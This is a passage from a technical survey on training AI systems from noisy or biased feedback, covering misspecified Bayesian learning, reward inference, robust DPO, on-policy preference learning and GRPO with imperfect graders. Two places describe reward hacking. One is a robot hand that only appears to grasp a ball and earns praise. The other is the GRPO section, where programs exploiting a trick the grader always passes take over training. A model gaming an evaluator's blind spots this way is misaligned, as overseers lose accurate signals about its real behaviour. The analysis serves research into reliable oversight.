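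The reason is that the log-odds follow the same random walk as before. Each label adds ln[p_θ(x)/p_η(x)] to the log-odds of θ against a rival η. The average step is D(p*‖p_η) − D(p*‖p_θ), so the log-odds drift toward the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. In the opening example, the correct answer is "yes", but only 40% of the labels are "yes". Under the system's model, 80% of labels would be "yes" if "yes" were correct and 20% if it were not. The divergence is 0.38 for the true hypothesis and 0.10 for the false one, so the false hypothesis gains an average of 0.28 per label. After fifty labels it has gained about 13.9, which multiplies the odds in its favor by about a million.

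If two hypotheses are equally close, the theorem doesn't determine which one the posterior will favour, and the posterior may never settle on either. Suppose the annotators in the opening example are right exactly half the time. After 100 labels, the lead of one answer over the other has a standard deviation of ten, so the system often computes odds of a million to one in favour of one answer. With more labels, the lead changes sides again and again.

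"Closest" here means closest at predicting labels. If the system only has to predict what annotators will choose, the posterior concentrates on its best hypothesis for that task. If the system has to find the truth, a wrong model is harmless when the closest hypothesis is right about the point in question, as in the 60% case.

Whether the system learns the right ranking can depend on which pairs it asks annotators to compare. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but click at random in 10% of comparisons. If the system doesn't account for the random clicks, the gaps between its fitted scores will be too small. It still gets the order right if it compares every pair equally often, because the fitted scores then rank items by their share of wins.

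Now suppose the system compares only three pairs from four essays. Essay A is 6 log-odds units better than essay D, and the system compares them directly. A wins 95% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2.9. Essay B is 5 units better than D, but the system compares them only through essay C, which is halfway between them. B beats C 88% of the time, and C beats D 88% of the time, so each fitted gap is 2.0. The system therefore places B 4.0 units above D and ranks it above A. More labels on the same three pairs would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong order.

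### When the system's choices shape its data

Many systems choose their next question or output according to what they currently believe, so the closest hypothesis can change as they learn. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend Berk's theorem to this situation. Their learner repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and updates its beliefs. They prove that the posterior gathers on hypotheses that come close to minimising

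K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(x) · D(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x))

where the sum runs over the actions x, and σ(x) is the share of past rounds in which the learner took action x. Q(·|x) gives the true probabilities of the results of that action, and Q_θ(·|x) the probabilities under hypothesis θ. A hypothesis can therefore do well by fitting the results of common actions, even if it is badly wrong about rare ones.

Learning can settle only when the actions are the best ones given the beliefs, and the beliefs are the closest fit to the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, call this combination a Berk–Nash equilibrium and prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to one. The equilibrium may still be a poor one, as when the firm studied by Dai and colleagues gets stuck at the wrong price. A learner that always takes the action it considers best cannot reach some of these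 equilibria.

In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a learner may never settle on a single action. His learner is a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. In an illustration with invented numbers, the seller can charge 2 or 10 and considers two hypotheses about average sales. Under both, sales fall by three units for each one-unit increase in price, but they actually fall by four.

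| | Sales at a price of 2 | Sales at a price of 10 | Price with the higher revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| High demand | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Low demand | 27 | 3 | 2 |

At a price of 2, sales match the high-demand hypothesis exactly, so the seller raises the price to 10. Sales then fall to about 2, which is much closer to the low-demand hypothesis, so the seller lowers the price back to 2. This continues forever, like the swings between models that Dai and colleagues describe. If sales vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, the seller charges the wrong price in 44% of rounds, and revenue averages 47 instead of the possible 68.

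The seller's price never settles, but the share of time spent at each price does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto show that this happens in some of Nyarko's examples, and one of their own examples can be adapted to feedback from a viewer. A system recommends either a horror film or a comedy, and the viewer then reports which she would have preferred. She gets tired of whatever she is shown, so 75% of the time she would have preferred the other kind. All of the system's hypotheses treat her preference as independent of what it shows her. If it recommends mostly horror, its estimate shifts toward comedy, and the reverse. In the long run, it recommends each half the time and estimates that she prefers comedy half the time. It therefore predicts that 50% of its recommendations will match her preference, but only 25% do. Its records would reveal the discrepancy, but none of its hypotheses can account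 for it.

To find out when learning converges, Esponda and colleagues track how often each action has been taken, as a share of all past actions. In round t, the new action moves these shares towards itself by a step of 1/t. If the shares converge, they converge to an equilibrium. Convergence is certain if there is one equilibrium that the shares move towards from every starting point, and they approach it at a uniform rate. If there are several equilibria, the learner can converge to any strict one, with positive probability from at least some starting beliefs. An equilibrium is strict if the same action remains the only best choice even when the learner has occasionally done something else. The probability of converging to an equilibrium that the shares move away from is zero.

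A stronger result holds when each hypothesis is a single number between 0 and 1, as with the viewer's preference for comedy. If every mix of actions has exactly one closest hypothesis and only finitely many hypotheses can occur in equilibrium, then beliefs are certain to converge, though the actions may not. This is because the closest hypothesis can only move up or down a line, so it can't move in a circle.

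With more dimensions, even the shares of the actions can cycle forever. Esponda and colleagues describe this happening to a learner with three actions, where taking any one of them for long enough makes another look best. Because the steps shrink as 1/t, each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so a long record from such a learner could easily look as if it had settled.

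A 2021 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack adds a condition for when several hypotheses are equally close. Roughly, the learner can settle on an action only if it is a best choice under each of them. An action that is best only for a particular mixture of beliefs can't last, because the posterior keeps shifting between the tied hypotheses, as it does with annotators who are right half the time. But if one action is strictly the best under all of them, the learner is almost certain to settle on it from some starting beliefs.

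### Counting the same evidence twice

A system's choices also shape its data if annotators see its verdict and repeat it. Suppose annotators are 80% accurate when they judge for themselves, but half of them repeat whatever the system currently believes. Then 90% of the labels are right while the system is right, but only 40% are right while it is wrong, as in the opening example, so it tends to become more confident in its error. If the system starts at even odds and counts every label as independent, it settles permanently on the wrong answer for 8.6% of items, compared with none if annotators didn't repeat its verdict.

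In general, a wrong verdict sustains itself if the share of annotators who repeat it is above 1 − 1/(2a), where a is their accuracy when they judge for themselves. This threshold is 37.5% at 80% accuracy and 29% at 70%. Below it, repetition delays correction but doesn't prevent it.

The system can avoid the problem by counting observations instead of reports. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* traces each report back to the original observations behind it. The exact posterior depends only on the set of distinct observations. One observation with 80% accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1, and eight repetitions should leave those odds unchanged. Counting all nine reports as independent would give odds of about 262,000 to 1.

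The same paper tests two small language models on this task. After ordinary fine-tuning, eight repetitions shifted their log-odds by an average of 1.0 and 1.1, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about three. With additional training to keep the answer constant when a report added nothing new, the shifts fell to 0.09 and 0.12. The models still responded to new observations, so they had not learned to ignore all later reports. However, the prompts stated which reports were repetitions, whereas real annotators may not mention, or even know, that they took their opinion from the system.

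### Inferring what people want from what they do

Systems that infer a person's goals from their actions need a model of how people act on their goals. This model plays the same role as the assumed accuracy of annotators. A common choice is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-term value. The system then looks for the reward function under which the recorded actions are most likely.

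Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their theorem covers actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any recorded data, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

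In the construction, this person behaves as the model predicts unless their reward falls in some small range, in which case they strongly favour the exact angles that appear in the data. Those angles cover such a tiny part of the scale that this bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But it might make the recorded actions a billion times more likely under a reward in that range than the model predicts. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to match the data exactly.

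They also prove a reassuring result, for people whose behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way:

expected squared error of the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the recorded actions peaks at the best-fitting reward. The proof requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward, so once raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

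The number of recorded actions doesn't appear in the bound, so more data from the same person doesn't improve the guarantee. A better human model does, but halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%. The guarantee can also be very loose for particular biases, such as caring too little about the future. Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence for that bias is 50, too large to be useful, when there are five actions, rewards of up to 1, and a person who discounts each later step by a factor of 0.8 while the model assumes 0.9.

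Hong and colleagues checked the relationship in simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, and found no case in which a small error in the human model caused a large error in the reward. One test used recordings of ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained an imitation of these players and moved the assumed model towards it in steps, and the reward error fell as the model got closer. But every step in this test was in the right direction, and a researcher refining a theory of human behaviour can't be sure that each change is an improvement.

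### Evaluators with false beliefs

A person may want the right thing but misunderstand what the system has done, as with the misleading camera angle. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If an evaluator praises a robot hand that only appears to be grasping a ball, a system that correctly models their belief that the grasp succeeded can learn that they value grasping.

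In Lang and Forré's model, every output has features, and the evaluator gives each feature a weight. The true value of an output is the sum of its real features, each multiplied by its weight. The score is the same sum calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present. The system is given the scores, the real features and the believed features, and has to find the weights.

One of their examples concerns computer code. The table shows the features the evaluator perceives in four blocks of code. The scores come from invented weights of −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

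| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. If the system assumes that evaluators notice everything, it finds the correct weights for the other three features and a weight of zero for vulnerabilities. These weights reproduce all four scores exactly, so the data contain no sign of the error.

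If the system has accurate information about what the evaluator missed, it can infer that none of the scores depends on the weight for vulnerabilities, so that weight could be −5, 0 or 5. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as all the differences in true value that can result from changing the weights without changing any score. If the system picks among the possible weights arbitrarily, it might reward vulnerabilities.

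Now suppose the evaluator sees a fifth block with one vulnerability and a validity of 1, notices the vulnerability this time, and gives a score of −2. Since validity is worth 3, the weight for vulnerabilities must be −5, which resolves the ambiguity. The system can also infer that block 4 is really worth −2, although the evaluator gave it 3.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator perceived in the outputs they scored. So the evaluator's beliefs don't have to be accurate, as long as they are varied enough and the system knows them. Prior knowledge about how much the evaluator values each feature can make up for missing scores. For example, if the system knew that the evaluator disliked vulnerabilities exactly as much as they liked validity, the first four blocks would be enough.

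Nobody has an exact list of an evaluator's beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the exact model allows. However, the broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, so the evaluator may have to score more outputs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but report no experiment. Their main results also assume that the system knows every score exactly, with no random error.

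### Corrections and what they assume

The most direct way to correct a bias is to include it in the model. If annotators favour long responses, for instance, the log-odds of preferring A to B could be

s_A − s_B + β(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

where s is a response's quality, ℓ is its length, and β is the strength of the bias. But if every response has its own freely chosen score, no number of labels can determine β. Setting β to zero and adding βℓ to each score gives exactly the same predictions. The system needs something else to separate quality from length, such as pairs of responses that differ only in length and that it can assume are equally good. Alternatively, it can require the scores to depend only on features other than length. If good responses really do tend to be longer, however, this correction may remove some of their real quality.

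*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* describes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the bias. After each label, the learner moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, and this fraction shrinks over time, for example as 1/n after n labels. The paper proves that the learner's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. In the opening example, where 40% of the labels are "yes", the Bayesian system becomes certain that "yes" is wrong and predicts that 20% of labels will be "yes". The learner with shrinking updates ends up assigning a probability of one third to "yes" being right, and correctly predicts 40%.

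This learner still favours the wrong answer, because the method improves its predictions of the labels, but not necessarily its knowledge of the truth. The predictions become exactly right only if some mixture of the hypotheses matches the real frequencies. The end point also depends on the method of updating. Raising the likelihood of each label to a fixed power below one also slows learning, but leads to the same end point as ordinary Bayesian updating.

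To correct a bias towards the truth, a system can compare the biased labels with a smaller set that it trusts. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for a language model trained mainly on comparisons by an AI judge. They also have a smaller set of pairs labelled by humans, and get the AI judge to label those pairs as well. In one of their methods, the corrected training loss is

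average loss with the AI labels − weighted average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

where the second average covers the pairs that have both labels.

The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 60% of 100,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs of the same kind, the judge prefers the longer response 60% of the time and humans prefer it 50% of the time. Subtracting this ten-point difference from the 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%. Pooling all 101,000 labels would give 59.9%, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing the two kinds of label generally fails to remove the bias and may reinforce it.

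The small trusted set limits the accuracy of the correction. If humans and the AI judge disagree on 12% of pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.1 percentage points. If they disagree on 30%, it is 1.7 points, slightly worse than the 1.6 points from using the 1,000 human labels alone. Adding a large biased dataset therefore improves the estimate only if its labels agree with the trusted ones fairly often.

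The trusted human-labelled pairs must also cover the kinds of response that the AI judge labels. If the two sets contain the same kinds of response in different proportions, Xia and colleagues reweight the human-labelled pairs to match. Reweighting can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the human-labelled set.

Finally, the method takes the human labels as the standard. If the humans and the AI judge both prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth, their labels do not differ, so the method has nothing to subtract and the preference remains in the training data.

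## Proofs about training language models on noisy labels

The correction Xia and colleagues propose needs a set of trusted labels. If annotators' errors are random flips, a developer who knows the flip rate can correct the training loss without trusted labels.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the loop of comparisons, reward model and policy that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. For a language model, the policy's outputs are responses to prompts, and training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. The aim is to maximise

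average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy takes π₀, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), and rescales.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reads this formula backwards. The reward of a response must be β ln[π(response)/π₀(response)], plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model the constant cancels, which leaves

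log-odds of preferring A to B = β × (ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

The policy therefore predicts the labels itself, and DPO adjusts it to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Suppose β is 0.1 and annotators prefer A 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.85. Then training has to raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of e^8.5, or nearly 5,000. Because a response may contain hundreds of words, each needs to become only slightly more or less likely to produce this change.

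### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose annotators would prefer A to B with probability p, and a random slip then reverses each label with probability ε. The share of labels that favour A is

p(1−ε) + (1−p)ε = ½ + (1−2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping preference labels at rate ε multiplies the preference's margin over one half by 1−2ε. At a 20% flip rate, a 90% preference looks like 74%.

At the start of DPO training, the policy equals π₀ and predicts 50% for every pair. The average push towards A is proportional to the gap between the observed share and 50%, so a 20% flip rate weakens it by 40%. Flips also change the final policy. With unlimited labels on this pair, its log-odds settle at 1.05 instead of 2.20, so it still favours the right response, but by less than it should.

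### A loss that allows for flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this by replacing the loss on each observed label with

[(1−ε) × loss for the observed label − ε × loss for the reverse label] / (1−2ε)

To see why this works, let a be the loss for the unflipped label and b the loss for its reverse. With probability 1−ε the label stays the same, and the numerator is (1−ε)a − εb. With probability ε it flips, and the numerator is (1−ε)b − εa. In the average, the terms in b cancel and (1−ε)²a − ε²a remains, which equals (1−2ε)a. Dividing by 1−2ε leaves a, the loss without flips.

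Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the policy gives the unflipped label a probability of 90%. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, so it is 0.11 for that label and 2.30 for its reverse. The corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. Averaged over flips, the ordinary loss is 0.54, while the corrected loss is 0.11, which matches the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because each label now has more influence. The difference between the two possible losses grows from 2.2 to 3.7, a factor of 1/(1−2ε), where ε is the flip rate.

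Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, adds the loss for the reverse label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Adding it treats each label as only partly certain. If the labels already contain flips, the flips shrink the margin and conservative DPO shrinks it again, so the 90% preference ends up at 64%.

Another option is to include the flips in the predicted probability and then maximise the likelihood as usual. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that this loss is not an unbiased estimate of the clean one, but with unlimited labels its minimum is still in the right place. This is because, if 20% of labels are flipped, the predicted probability for the labels is 74% exactly when the policy's own preference is 90%.

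Because robust DPO subtracts a loss, the corrected loss for a pair with a single label has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy grows more certain of that label. Each robust DPO update equals DPO's update plus a term of ε/(1−2ε), which is one third at a 20% flip rate and does not shrink as certainty increases. Chowdhury and colleagues limit the size of the parameters in their proof, which prevents confidence from growing indefinitely. A policy that cannot fit each pair separately also has some protection, since flipped and unflipped labels on similar pairs push it in opposite directions.

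### The cost in labels

For policies in which training changes only the last layer of the network, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(1/(1−2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of labels. To cancel the factor in front, n must grow by its square.

| Flip rate | 1−2ε | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
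|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

This is again the square of the edge over random guessing, which also sets the number of labels needed in Karger and colleagues' crowdsourcing theorem. The multipliers compare two upper bounds and are most accurate for pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split. If annotators prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the standard large-sample formula shows that estimating the size of the gap takes 5.9 times as many labels, because flipped votes for A outnumber the genuine votes for B.

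A small parameter error guarantees a good policy only if the responses in the dataset vary along every feature that matters. Annotators can't compare a kind of response that π₀ never writes. When training changes the whole network, the bound also contains a term that more labels do not remove.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. They flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. In a version with a separate reward model, the corrected loss raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94, still below the 0.99 reached with clean labels. The task is easy, the flips fit the theory's assumptions exactly, and the experimenters knew the flip rate.

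### When the flip rate is unknown

A developer who assumes a flip rate of ε′ when the true rate is ε will, with enough labels, train the policy towards a preference of

½ + [(1−2ε)/(1−2ε′)] · (p − ½)

Guessing too low a flip rate is safer than guessing too high. For the pair with a 90% preference and a true flip rate of 20%, assuming a flip rate of 10% leads to a preference of 80%, which is too weak but in the right direction. Assuming 30% leads to a preference of 110%, which no policy can reach, so the loss pushes the policy's confidence up for as long as training continues.

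Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means training with several assumed rates and keeping the one that does best on held-out comparisons. The held-out labels contain flips too, so the choice of rate can depend on how the developer scores the policies. If the developer counts how often each policy picks the labelled winner, random flips shrink every policy's margin over 50% by the same factor, so the best policy still scores highest. But if the developer checks predicted probabilities against the labels, the policy trained with no correction will tend to score highest, because 74% of the labels favour A.

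The flip rate can't be determined from labels on a single pair, however many there are. If B beats C in 74% of labels, the true preference could be 74% with no flips, or 90% with a 20% flip rate. Labels on several linked pairs can distinguish these cases if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose C also beats D in 74% of labels. B should then beat D in 89% of labels if there are no flips, but in 79% if the flip rate is 20%. However, a share below 89% could also mean that people don't choose as Bradley–Terry assumes.

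In practice, developers often guess the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a rate of 10% for Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51% over the starting model's, while ordinary DPO improved it by 46%.

### Stopping early

Training on noisy labels may also work without a correction. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a guarantee for ordinary DPO and similar losses when training stops after a limited number of steps. The guarantee concerns how often the trained model puts a new pair of responses in the wrong order.

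In their model, the network represents each prompt as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the embeddings form two clusters. One response is right for the prompts in one cluster and the other response for the rest. Before training, every predicted gap is zero, so every label pulls equally hard. The first update therefore moves the boundary between the clusters along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. If flips put a share ε of each cluster into the wrong group, this difference becomes

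(1−2ε) × (mean of one cluster − mean of the other)

Label noise shortens the difference vector but does not change its direction. With enough labels and few enough training steps, the boundary ends up in nearly the same place as it would with clean labels.

For clusters that are far enough apart, Im and Li bound the share of wrong orderings by a constant times

exp(−mγ²/[5(2+γ)])

where m is the length of the embedding and γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It enters through the number of labels, which must grow at least as 1/[γ²(1−2ε)²], ignoring logarithms. The clusters matter a great deal. With embeddings of 512 numbers, the exponent is −34 for γ = 1, so errors practically vanish, but it is only −0.75 for γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

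Im and Li then flipped up to half the labels in Anthropic datasets of statements that express particular behaviours, and trained Llama models on them. Accuracy persisted at higher flip rates for the behaviour that the model's embeddings separated more clearly. An instruction-tuned model, which separated both behaviours better, also tolerated higher flip rates than a smaller one.

The theory treats each response as a single token, roughly a word, so it describes a yes-or-no choice better than a comparison of two essays. The flip rate can vary between labels. Im and Li prove nearly the same result for annotators who err more often on prompts near the boundary between the clusters, and they expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate if each label has its own. However, if annotators mostly err in favour of long responses, the flips also shift the boundary towards length, and more labels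 make that shift more precise.

### Labelling the current policy's outputs

The guarantees so far concern labels that the developer collects only once. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study what happens when each round's labels compare responses from the latest policy.

The advantage comes from coverage. Suppose the target policy, which training should reach, often explains its reasoning, and π₀ almost never does. Then few of the first comparisons provide any information about explanations. Kim and colleagues define a coverage number C as the smallest number for which the variance of the target's responses is at most C times that of the sampling policy's responses, along every combination of features. When C is low, the comparisons are informative. If r is the distance between the two policies' parameters, C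 is at most e^(2r), so it can fall very quickly as the policy approaches the target.

Up to constants, a round of n labels leaves a squared error of about C/n. The table shows this rule applied from a starting distance of 4, with the worst case C = e^(2r) and 3,000 labels per round.

| Round | Coverage number at the start | Distance from the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
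| 3 | 1.1 | 0.019 |

Three rounds use 9,000 labels, whereas the rule requires about 8 million to reach the same distance with responses from π₀ alone. Kim and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind exists for some starting policies. For those policies, offline learning needs on the order of C/Δ² labels to reach an error of Δ. On-policy DPO needs a number of rounds that grows only with log(R/Δ), where R bounds the size of the parameters, and each round needs a batch whose size is the larger of R²/Δ² and C.

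The distance stops falling after a few rounds because each update in their algorithm uses only the latest batch, so reducing it further requires a larger batch. The first batch must also be big enough. With 150 labels per round in this example, the rule gives a distance of 4.5 after the first round, which is worse than the start, and there is no guarantee that learning will begin. Kim and colleagues infer that labels are most useful early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy must be precise. They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed design that varies every feature, which removes the dependence on C and requires only two rounds.

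The main theorem assumes that the model can represent the target policy, that this policy is log-linear in known features, and that the target's own responses vary along every feature. The coverage number, or an upper bound on it, must also grow regularly with distance.

The theorem also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Kim and colleagues note that if they don't, the policy converges to the preferences the annotators express. A loss like robust DPO's would presumably correct random flips if batches were about 1/(1−2ε)² times as large, but the theorem does not cover this. New rounds of feedback do not correct a bias that annotators share, so a policy that converges in three rounds may be converging to the wrong target.

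### Several sources that stay wrong

Developers often combine labels from crowd workers, experts and AI judges, each of which may depart from the ideal standard in a different way. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study how these departures affect regret over K episodes. In each episode, the system produces one output, and M sources compare it with an output from a fixed reference policy. Regret is the total shortfall across episodes in the chance that an ideal judge would prefer the system's output to the reference.

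Each source has a mismatch budget ω. This is the most that its probabilities of preferring the system's output can differ from the ideal judge's, added up over all the episodes. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is on the order of

√(K/M) + ω

and prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. With 25 sources it is 20. The second term doesn't depend on the number of sources.

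For example, one of two outputs might beat the reference with probability 55% and the other with probability 50%, while every source chooses at random. The mismatch is at most five percentage points per episode, so ω is 500 over 10,000 episodes. The labels carry no information about which output is better, and a system that picks the worse one half the time falls short by 250 over those episodes, however many sources it has. If the mismatch stays at a fixed size, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall goes to zero.

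Ignoring a small mismatch can greatly increase regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has regret on the order of ω√K over K episodes. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for their algorithm with four sources. The naive learner keeps choosing options its biased estimates favour, and its confidence intervals are too narrow to include the truth. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to labels on unfamiliar kinds of output, where a few biased labels could move the estimate a long way.

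If the system must also learn how its environment responds to its actions, the regret has another term that grows as √K and doesn't shrink with more sources. This affects a robot more than a chatbot writing a single reply, because each word the chatbot writes is just added to the text so far. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the true mismatch exceeds that limit.

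### Graders that pass or fail each output

Some training uses no comparisons. A grader, which may be a person, a language model or a set of software tests, passes or fails each output, and the policy learns to pass. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt.
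2. The grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Let p be the share of bad outputs. The grader's true positive rate is the share of good outputs it passes, and its false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it passes. Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For a grader that misjudges each output with probability ε, J equals 1−2ε.

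The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, a bad output with advantage A moves the log-odds of p by A(1−p), and a good output moves them by −Ap. Averaging over all outputs gives −p(1−p)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so for a learning rate η

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1−p)²

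Every factor except J is positive, so the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards one if J is negative. If J is zero, the share does not change on average, but it drifts at random because each group is a finite sample.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation supports this estimate when half the outputs are bad and the grader errs equally in both directions. The slowdown is greater later in training. When only 1% of outputs are bad, a grader with 25% errors in each direction makes learning about nine times slower than a perfect grader does, because most of the variation in rewards is then noise.

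The conclusion also depends on leaving out the penalty for moving away from π₀. With the penalty, p settles where the penalty balances the effect of the grader's feedback, at a value that depends on J. Suppose half of π₀'s outputs are bad and the penalty is strong enough that training with a perfect grader would leave 7% bad. Under the same equation, a grader with a 25% error rate leaves 18% bad, however long training continues.

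The policy must produce some correct outputs at the start, since GRPO can only make existing behaviour more common. If 1% of attempts at a problem are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only 8% of the time. The derivation also assumes small updates and outputs sampled from the current policy.

The assumption most likely to fail is that error rates stay fixed. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of most wrong ones, but always passes programs that contain a certain trick. If 1% of the wrong programs use the trick, J (the pass rate for correct programs minus the pass rate for wrong ones) starts at 0.79. Training removes the ordinary wrong programs until only correct programs and those with the trick remain. J is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and programs with the trick take over. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but in that case a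 positive J at the start determines only which way the policy moves first.

### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated software test results as correct labels and flipped them at chosen rates. They used no penalty and ran each setting five times, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

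| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the speed does not always match. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that the model with J = −0.1 will move at about an eighth of the speed of the model whose grader failed 70% of correct programs. Instead, it lost nearly 13 percentage points while the other gained three. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model writes longer programs, which the software cuts off and scores as failures, so J falls further.

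The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that passing wrong programs does more harm than failing correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their long-run rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since the last errors disappear faster when the grader never fails a correct program. The early behavior of the same equation explains the result better. When 87% of programs are wrong, a grader that never passes a wrong program gives few rewards, all to correct programs, and learning should be more than twice as fast as with a grader that never fails a correct one.

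Training lasted only two passes through the problems, and the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one at the end. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction but can't show whether the final accuracy would be the same. The flips were also independent across attempts, whereas a real set of tests that misses a bug usually passes the same wrong program every time.

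## Experiments with simulated annotators

Rad and colleagues' test on Python problems uses the same design as most simulation studies. The experimenter takes a set of labels as correct, corrupts some of them by a known rule, trains a system on the result, and scores it against the uncorrupted standard. Because the runs differ only in the corruption and in chance, repeating them shows how much harm the corruption does. But the standard may itself be flawed. For example, a reward model that overrates long summaries will give high scores to a policy that writes them.

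### Scripted teachers

In 2021, Lee and colleagues published B-Pref, a benchmark for methods that train simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. A scripted teacher, which has access to the true reward of each clip, supplies the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, describe five ways in which the teacher can depart from the true rewards:

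- **Random choice:** it picks the better clip with the Bradley–Terry probability, so it errs most on close pairs.
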